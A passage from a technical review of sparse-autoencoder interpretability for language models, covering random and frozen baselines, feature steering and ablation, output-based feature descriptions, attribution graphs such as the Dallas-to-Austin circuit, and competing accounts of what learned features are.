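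The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and that component could point at a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any soft-frozen one is practically zero, which rules out close matches but still allows partial ones. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of only about 0.31, the editing score fell modestly to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Scores at this level therefore need little alignment with true features, so they don't prove that the directions are aligned.

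Two of the tests have weaknesses. As in the study by Klotz and colleagues, a large dictionary inflates probing scores because it offers more chance matches. The editing score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores mostly show that the edits barely worked with either kind of SAE.

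### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a negative control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that a repeated word got unrelated noise each time it appeared.

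Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned. The scores for trained and random versions were further apart in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

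The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

Here q_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. Like the shuffled network in the first section, random models mostly yield features for particular words, which are the easiest to describe accurately.

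The best defense of SAEs is that they may be describing a random network correctly. Text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. If the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, a layer with random weights W turns them into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the strengths z the same for each input, so an SAE could recover z from the layer's output even though the layer has only passed on the structure of its inputs without learning it.

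This is probably only part of the explanation. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random two-layer networks also made unstructured noise easier to reconstruct sparsely, so the network may add some of the sparsity itself. They leave open which effect matters more. They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the record of a game, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on.

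Neither account implies that a trained model's features are fake. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and their entropy results suggest that they do. But a description such as "the token 'file'" can be true, specific and stable across training runs and still describe only the text, not the model. Adding a random network as a control would also make the tests of the atomic theory more informative, because features that persisted across its SAEs would point to atoms of language rather than of the model.

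### What a passed control would look like

Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new SAE should train all three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, score them on every test used to support the SAE, and repeat the training with several seeds. They advise looking at the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test. If the SAE scored 0.90 and a baseline scored 0.88 in a single run, the gap would be weak evidence for the SAE. If the SAE scored 0.90 and every baseline stayed below 0.70 across seeds, the score would at least depend on what the SAE had learned.

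To show that its features depend on what the language model has learned, the SAE would also have to beat one trained on a randomised copy of the model. Comparing averages could hide the difference, because a dictionary can contain thousands of word detectors alongside a few hundred features that required training. It would be better to check, for each feature, whether the random model's SAE has one that fires on the same tokens. Feature directions can't be compared because the two models do not share a space. Features with a close counterpart may only reflect the text. The best candidates for something the model has learned to represent would be features that have no close counterpart, recur across seeds, and have descriptions that beat their near neighbours.

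Synthetic data with planted features can also test an SAE design if the data resemble real activations in their frequencies, correlations and crowding. The design should recover rare and nested features without being given the right L0. Recovery on easier synthetic data is a poor guide to performance on real activations. TopK was the best design at finding planted features, but on Gemma its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

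## Does intervening on a named feature do what the name says?

A feature's effect on the model can be quite different from what its description suggests, even if the feature depends on what the model has learned. The description usually reflects when the feature fires, while the effect depends on the feature's decoder direction. The SAE's loss does not require the inputs that activate a feature and its decoder direction to concern the same subject.

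*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The two topics are related, since English has phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". But someone who knew only when the feature fires might expect amplifying it to produce text about business.

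Templeton and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a feature's name. The concept must reliably be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature's activation must produce relevant behaviour. The second condition matters most for names like "deception". They point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different, and a feature that fires on passages about lying could be involved in any of them.

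### How steering and ablation work

An intervention on feature i has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt as far as the SAE's layer and take the activation vector x.
2. Use the encoder to compute the feature's activation, fᵢ(x).
3. Choose a new activation m and add the difference to x along the feature's decoder direction:

$$x' = x + (m - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

4. Run the remaining layers on x′ and compare the output with the original.

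Ablation sets m to zero, which removes the feature. Steering sets m to a high value to amplify the feature, or to a negative value to push the vector in the opposite direction. Step 3 leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

In the first section's invented example, the token "dogs" had the vector (1.7, 1.4), and feature 1 was active at 2.0 with the direction (0.8, 0.6). Ablating the feature leaves the vector (0.1, 0.2), and steering its activation up to 5 gives (4.1, 3.2). Suppose the later layers score the word "puppy" at half the vector's first number. The score is 0.85 normally, 0.05 after ablation and 2.05 after steering. For a given change in activation, the effect depends only on the decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it.

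Ablating every feature takes one run of the model per feature, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. The usual estimate, called attribution, multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output would change along the feature's decoder direction. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that the effect of ablation correlated much more closely with attribution than with activation, which suggests that how strongly a feature fires is a relatively poor guide to how much it affects the output.

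For an intervention to support a feature's name, we should be able to predict the effect from the name. Amplifying a coffee feature should make the model more likely to mention coffee where a text could mention a drink, suppressing it should make this less likely, and unrelated text should change little. Changing other features by the same amount should not have the same effect. With some names, we can't predict even the direction of the change. Ronge and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic researchers that features with labels about discrimination may affect discrimination in the output without increasing or decreasing it predictably.

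### Descriptions drawn from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual descriptions, based on activating examples, with two kinds based on the output. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here v_f is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A language model writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second kind, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and bases the description on the tokens whose scores change most.

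The researchers tested every description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, based on the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the described feature while the model under study continued open prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with two random features. They adjusted the strengths so that all three features disturbed the model's predictions equally. A judge read the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

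For SAE features from the residual stream (the main vector that runs through all the layers) of Gemma 2 2B, the usual descriptions, based on activating examples, passed the output test 49.2 percent of the time. VocabProj reached 56.5 percent and TokenChange 54.9 percent. These scores include lucky guesses. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for only about 24 percent of features with the usual descriptions and 35 percent with VocabProj.

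The ranking reversed on the input test. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, descriptions from activating examples passed 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for VocabProj descriptions. For Gemma, giving the describing model both kinds of evidence improved results on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. It therefore seems better by default to describe both when a feature fires and what it promotes.

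Descriptions based on the output predictably do better on a test of the output, especially for TokenChange, which uses the same intervention as the test. The comparison still matters for the usual descriptions, because people use those to choose features for steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several scores based on inputs correlate negatively with a score based on intervention. Selecting features by detection score could therefore make steering worse.

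To see how the two kinds of description differ, they read both for 100 Gemma features:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They match | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

One feature's activating examples suggested political events and milestones, while the tokens it promoted were about days, weeks and months. These are compatible, since the feature could be promoting dates in political news. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so a feature's activating examples and promoted tokens are probably unrelated more often than the 13 percent measured.

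Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features with no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 features listed as dead on Neuronpedia, using the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those trained on the output of MLP layers, the blocks that contain the model's neurons. Most successes came from prompts with only two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one other. Some features may have responded to the token's unusual position rather than its meaning.

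A vague description can pass the output test because the other two features are random, just as it can pass a detection test with random excerpts. The methods also rely on the model's vocabulary, so they suit a feature for war much better than one for a token's position in a sentence. The evaluation does not distinguish concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

### Choosing features by their effect

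If names based on inputs predict effects poorly, steering should improve when researchers choose features by their effects on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) tests this with two scores. Both use the tokens that a feature's direction promotes when projected onto the vocabulary. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified.

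Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. This is one explanation for why SAEs steered poorly in AxBench, which chose features by label. The study covers only single features from the residual streams of Gemma 2 models, so other parts of a model may behave differently.

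Statistical selection has a similar problem. Many researchers choose the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that these features were not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper suggests adding such features to the selection, since the dictionary may have split one concept among them.

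### What worked and what broke in the coffee study

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features per layer. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative coefficient suppresses the feature. The basic method worked. Steering with a feature for regret, mourning and sadness made the model respond to cheerful prompts in a melancholy tone, and steering with one for lists made it answer a question about photosynthesis as a labelled list. Other features behaved less predictably.

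| Feature's description | Coefficient | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2 | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee |
| References to the effects of coffee on health | 5 | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee |
| References to the effects of coffee on health | 6 | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | hot tea, then coffee |
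| Mentions of tennis and related terms | 1 | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer |
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | 2 | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | tennis |
| References to pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American Robin |
| References to coffee | −20 | a sentence about lowering something at a funeral | coffin | casket and similar words |

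In the coffin case, steering worked and only the description was wrong. The layer 29 feature responds to the string "coff", and suppressing it made the model avoid a word with that string, so the input and output sides agree. The same is true of a feature described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences. It also fires on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it made the model write about "the way a picture looks" instead of a picture's exposure.

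Tennis and the pigeons are harder to explain. The pigeon feature fires on "Racing Pigeon", yet the model didn't name a pigeon at any steering strength tested. For tennis, the weaker setting may have made baseball less likely and tennis more likely, but not enough for the word "tennis" to appear. The published evidence can't show this because it has only one continuation at each setting. Next-token probabilities before and after steering would be much more informative.

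The useful range of steering strengths also varies by feature. The feature for coffee and health began to damage the model's grammar at a coefficient of 8, while others had no visible effect below 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers, was chaotic in early ones and did little in late ones. Anthropic researchers had reported that coefficients between −5 and 5 do not significantly reduce a model's scores on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature could pass that check because it has little effect on anything.

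Ronge and colleagues present these as chosen examples, so they don't give a failure rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying in a method meant for safety. That concern is fair for anyone who wants to control a model by picking a feature from its description, but it is less relevant to whether well-tested features can be useful.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known evidence that a named concept plays a role in a model's reasoning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

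To find out, they used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which differs from an SAE in that it predicts what the model's MLP layers will output. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a^k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

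$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

where the matrix W^{k→ℓ} holds the directions that features at layer k write at layer ℓ.

Replacing all the MLP layers with these predictions gives a replacement model made of features that people can try to interpret. It is only a rough copy. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50 percent of test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or was more than 80 percent confident, so it was harder than ordinary text.)

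For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add terms that correct the prediction errors. They also fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at their values in the original model. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues stress that it may compute them differently.

The next step is to draw a graph of how the features influence one another. Once the attention patterns are fixed, the influence of feature s on feature t is simply

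$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. If a feature for Texas is active at 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2. Adding up all such contributions gives the target feature's input. The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it and group related features by hand into "supernodes" with names such as "Texas" or "say Austin".

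In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin". A more direct path also led from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

After fixing the names and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

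For the main test, they repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than making a model talk about coffee. If the California features only promoted their own subject, we would expect the answer "California". The model instead answered "Sacramento", which suggests that later steps combined the state with the request for a capital. However, some features in the "California" group may promote "Sacramento" directly. Making the same swap in a prompt about a state's governor, for example, would help rule this out.

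Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because the intervention holds activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

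### A name for a group

Turning "Austin" into "Sacramento" took a whole group of features, so the experiment supports the name "Texas" for the group but may imply little about its individual members. In an invented example, a "Texas" group has five features, which change the score of "Austin" by +1.2, +0.9, +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2, and "Austin" leads the next-highest answer by 2.0. Removing the whole group lowers the score by 2.5 and changes the answer. Removing any one feature lowers it by at most 1.2 and leaves the answer the same. The fourth feature barely raises the score and the fifth lowers it, but both are named "Texas".

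A feature may share a role with other features even if ablating it alone has no visible effect. If ablating a group of features has a large effect, we still need to test each member before giving it the group's name. The model may also have no single "Texas" feature.

Grouping features involves another choice, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) makes by rule instead of by hand. It tests features on short sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and names each one by its role. A feature that fires most strongly on "Texas" is named "Texas", while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name then form a supernode. Because the shared name is used to group the features, it can't also be evidence that they do the same thing.

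In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the groups made by a language model and by people for the same prompts partly agree. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, both include an intermediate step for basketball. The language model also has a separate group for the Spanish context in the Spanish version, and a "say football" group that competes with the right answer in the French version. The main steps seem fairly robust, but the number and boundaries of the groups are less so.

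A group can also have a sensible name and barely affect the model's output. *ADAG* (2026), which automates both the grouping and the descriptions, reports steering results for every group in the Dallas circuit of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its units appear to be neurons, not dictionary features. Steering "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 percent, and steering "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 percent. But when "western state capitals" was steered, the probability of "Austin" was still 96.5 percent. Many of the weak groups had labels about other states and their capitals. A reader who saw only the labels might think the model had considered and rejected those states, although the groups had little effect on its answer.

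### Are the most active features the best ones?

Circuit studies rely most on the features that contribute most, so the quality of those features matters more than the average across a dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out what a dictionary would need for explanations in terms of its features to be meaningful. They call the goal a set of "atomic interpretable units" and derive five criteria from it:

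- Non-redundancy: no two features stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a feature.
- Monosemanticity: each feature stands for one concept.
- No dead units: every feature is in use.
- Sparsity: few features are active on any one input.

The first four describe a one-to-one match between features and concepts. The fifth is included because nobody could read an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term were clear.

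Most evaluations average over features as if they were all equally important. Zhang and Wang instead sort them by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total feature activation, so three features active at 6, 3 and 1 have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's overall dominance is the average over inputs. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8 percent of activation, although the dictionaries had thousands of features.

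To measure monosemanticity, Zhang and Wang gave a judge a feature's description and three excerpts with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to put the excerpts in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge succeeded 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. This gap is small on average but varies by SAE design. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, while two other designs showed no significant gap. The gap remained when they compared features that fired equally often.

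The difference in redundancy is larger. Two features count as redundant here if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only their share of the SAE's activation. A feature could be strongly active and have little effect on the output, as the gap between features' activation and the effect of ablating them suggests. Sorting features by the effect of ablating them would test the claim about computation. The most active features still have slightly less reliable descriptions than average, and their directions more often duplicate one another, which is a problem for anyone who reads those features first.

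Zhang and Wang also report a case in which differently described features have almost the same effect, which they call "feature sharding". In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only seven times together, although their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In 18 prompts where neither feature was active, adding either direction to the model's activations made the token "aim" more likely, and the two patterns of change in the output had a similarity of 0.94. The descriptions correctly distinguish the inputs that activate each feature, but a reader would also expect the features to have different effects.

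### Does an effect make a direction a unit?

Zhang and Wang call their criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because the model's later layers must also use the feature. Showing that a feature changes the output is some evidence that they do, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that exact direction as a unit.

Suppose later layers respond only to the direction of a unit vector u, and we steer along another unit vector d. Steering at strength m changes the response by m(u · d). If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, u · d is 0.5, so steering at strength 4 along d changes the response as much as steering at strength 2 along u. It also adds about 3.5 units at right angles to u, which will cause side effects if other parts of the model respond to them. Otherwise, no test of the output will show that we used the wrong direction.

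The "short" feature from the absorption study is a similar case in a real model. It affected spelling mainly through the part of its direction that meant "starts with S", so for this task the model was using that component and not the whole feature. If several split features near a probe's direction steer equally well, their success doesn't show which of them, if any, is the model's own unit.

The Texas experiment has the same limitation. At any layer, swapping one group of features for another adds a single vector to the activations:

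$$\Delta = \sum_i (m_i - a_i)\,d_i$$

Later layers receive only this total, and many other sets of features could add up to the same vector. So while the output "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model has an intermediate state with the role of "Texas", it can't show that the features in the group are the right way to divide that state.

We could test whether a direction is a unit by intervening on its parts. The meta-SAEs split the "Einstein" direction into parts that include "scientist" and "Germany". If the model computes with those parts separately, changing only the "Germany" part should affect its answers about Einstein's nationality but not about his profession. If neither part has much effect until both are present, that would suggest the model responds to their combination. The changes should stay within the range that occurs in ordinary text, since a very large change in almost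 any direction may disrupt the output. We would also need to compare the results with those for directions from another training run that reconstruct the same activations equally well.

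## Competing accounts of what the features are

No experiment so far has settled whether the directions in an SAE's dictionary are units of the model, and researchers who accept the same results draw different conclusions. Some think SAEs find real units imperfectly. Others think there is no single right set of units, others that features only need to be useful, and still others that the real units have a different form.

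### Three claims in one hypothesis

When researchers talk about a model's features, they often make three claims at once:

- Directions: the model represents a property by adding a vector in a fixed direction, and the vector is longer when the property is stronger.
- A definite list: the properties are discrete and countable, so two researchers with good enough methods would end up with the same ones.
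- Names: each property on the list has a meaning that a short text can express.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a model might represent hue with a circle of directions, with a direction for every hue but no fixed number of hues. A random matrix has a definite list of columns, but the columns don't represent anything.

In a 2024 essay, *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind considers it well supported that networks represent many features as directions. He finds it much more speculative that they represent all or nearly all features this way, and he considers the discovery of more directions only weak evidence for it. He adds that SAE research often assumes each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the claim that networks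 represent nearly everything as directions.

One of his reasons for doubt is that a system can follow a rule without representing it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer says of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play correctly, but nothing in the program represents the rule. The play results from the program's parts working together, so a complete dictionary of what the program represents would not include the rule. If a language model's tendency to flatter users arose this way, a search for "flattery" might return a feature that detects flattering text, but the tendency itself would have no feature.

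Another reason is that some parts may make sense only together. In a binary counter, the third digit from the right is 1 for the numbers 4 to 7, 12 to 15 and so on. That description is exact, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know that the digit is part of a number.

A defender could reply that the strong hypothesis is a working assumption that researchers can drop wherever it fails. That is reasonable if they also look for failures with other methods, because a method that can only return directions won't reveal those failures by itself.

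### Real units, found imperfectly

Templeton and colleagues argue that dictionary learning is the natural method if models represent concepts as directions and the superposition hypothesis is right. In a 2024 note, their co-author Chris Olah calls a representation linear if combining properties adds their vectors and strengthening a property lengthens its vector. A feature can meet both conditions and still need several dimensions.

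The best argument for this position is that features generalise in ways that SAE training does not require. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge. Many other features respond to the same concept in several languages. A dictionary that had only memorised patterns in its training text would not do this. The encoder reads only the model's activations, so the activations for the picture and the words must have something in common. This is good evidence for a shared direction, but weaker evidence that the SAE has drawn the feature's boundaries correctly.

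On this account, larger dictionaries should add rarer concepts in an orderly way. Templeton and colleagues do report a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. Better methods should also agree more closely with each other.

The main evidence against the position is that SAEs trained with different seeds or dictionary sizes learn different features. Its supporters can answer that the SAEs are at fault, and some of the faults, such as absorption, have known causes in the training objective. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their features are incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features capture the model's computations. But if researchers can blame every disagreement on the SAEs, no result can count against the position. To make it testable, supporters would need to say in advance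 how closely better SAEs should agree.

### A resolution for each task

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend either looking for them with other methods or trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Which SAE has the more useful features can depend on the task. Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three, which fired on letters, on digits and on encoded ASCII text. The single feature is better for detecting base64 in a document, because a detector built from the larger SAE has to combine three features, but finding encoded messages requires the larger SAE. Each SAE is better for one of these tasks, and neither task gives us a reason to call one SAE's features the model's own.

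If this position is right, the best dictionary size should depend on the task. The image study by Klotz and colleagues fits that prediction, since larger dictionaries matched human annotations better but responded less reliably when a single attribute changed.

However, dictionaries can differ in more than resolution. A feature described as "starts with S" that does not activate on "short" is wrong at any level of detail. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's atomic theory raises a more general objection. It predicts that a large enough dictionary with a suitable L0 will contain both general and specific features, so a researcher would not have to choose between them.

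Leask and colleagues could reply that someone must still decide which level to read, and that the most specific features may not be the most basic, as the Einstein feature suggests. But they would then be giving up part of their position, because if one dictionary can hold every level, there may be a definite list of features, and only the choice of which ones to use would depend on the task.

### Tools for finding hypotheses

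In their position paper, Peng and colleagues set aside the question of what the model uses. They distinguish acting on a known concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs, from discovering an unknown one. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks on headlines.

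To study what makes headlines engaging, a researcher trains an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, finds the features that best predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis about headlines, which the researcher can test by labelling new headlines. Features from headlines include questions about how to do something, and features from speeches in Congress include criticism of Congress for inaction. It doesn't matter whether the model that produced the vectors uses these features, because the hypotheses are about the texts.

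Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why SAEs did badly in the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, where the concepts were given in advance. A reconstruction x̂ is computed from the activation x, so it cannot contain more information about a concept C:

$$I(C;\hat{x}) \le I(C;x)$$

This is not conclusive by itself, because a classifier trained on few examples might learn faster from less information if it came in a more convenient form. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tested scarce data, unbalanced classes and noisy labels, and the SAE classifiers did no better than ordinary ones in any of these settings.

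Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues link the decision to these two studies, but the team's post (Smith et al.) also reported its own negative results. In one test, classifiers built on SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent in prompts than linear classifiers on the model's activations. The decision was about how useful SAEs are, and the team kept making them. Neuronpedia lists the team's later collection, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models.

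The hypothesis-finding approach can mislead researchers through chance results and bad descriptions. If someone tests 16,384 unrelated features at a 1 percent significance level, about 164 will pass by chance. If the Italy feature predicted something, a researcher following its bad description would test names of scientific authors. Testing each description on new data protects against both problems, but it would miss a real predictor whose description is wrong.

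Peng and colleagues' other main example fits the position less well. They count the work of Lindsey and colleagues as a success at discovering unknown concepts, but those were supposed to be concepts the model uses. An SAE can suggest that a model uses the concept of Texas, but researchers had to intervene on the model to confirm it.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some researchers, including Engels and colleagues (2024), accept that models have real features but doubt that each is a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite the Engels group's finding that a cluster of GPT-2's SAE features together represents the days of the week in a circle.

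Suppose day k, counting from Monday as 0, lies at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Moving forward three days rotates the point by three sevenths of a turn, and Sunday leads back to Monday. We can name the circle "day of the week" and one of its points "Thursday", but the horizontal coordinate has no sensible name. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They intervened on circles like this in two language models and found that the models used them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

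An SAE can represent a circle only by covering it with separate directions. For a quantity that varies smoothly around a circle of radius 1, suppose the SAE has n evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time. The points halfway between two directions are the hardest to reconstruct, with a squared error of

$$\sin^2(\pi/n)$$

Suppose a model's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary reconstructs each point using one of several evenly spaced directions. The largest squared error is 0.146 with 8 directions, 0.038 with 16 and 0.010 with 32. Each doubling reduces the error, so the dictionary keeps splitting the circle into more features as it grows, although the circle has not changed. Two directions at right angles and their opposites could reconstruct every point exactly, but most points would need two active features, which a sparsity objective discourages.

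*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters it has written on a line so that it can predict the next line break. The paper reports features that each fire most around a particular count. These features mark positions along a manifold (a smooth curve or surface), in this case a curve through activation space. "About 40 characters into the line" might describe one feature accurately, but its neighbours would have almost the same description. It is easier to name the whole curve and give each feature a position on it.

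These results count against the idea that every feature is one direction, but they don't refute linear representation in Olah's sense, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. A more serious difficulty is that any group of directions spans some subspace, so we need a reason to treat one group as a unit. Irreducibility is one such reason, but researchers must first find a candidate group to test. Engels and colleagues found theirs by clustering SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the value of such units depends on whether they capture the distinction under study.

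### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into many simple parts:

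$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later study in the same line, explains what each part does. For an input x, component c contributes

$$g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

so it reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The number g_c, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate network that estimates how much the component matters on this input.

Bushnaq and colleagues require the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any one input. They also require the model's output to stay nearly the same when they switch off the unimportant components, fully or partly, in any combination. During training, they search for the combinations that change the output most.

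That requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose part of a network copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Two components, one copying the horizontal part and the other the vertical part, do this correctly. On the input (1, 0), the vertical component contributes nothing, so it makes no difference whether it is on. Suppose a method instead creates a component for each common input, including one that reads and writes the direction (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0.6, 0.8). On the input (1, 0), the first component alone gives the right output. Turning on the second adds 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and changes the output to (1.36, 0.48), so these components don't meet the requirement.

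The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They varied the number of available components from half to four times that of their main run, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, including the cross-layer kind behind the Texas experiment, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is some of the best evidence that a method can find a definite list of components, though it could still depend on other choices, such as how heavily training penalises using many components.

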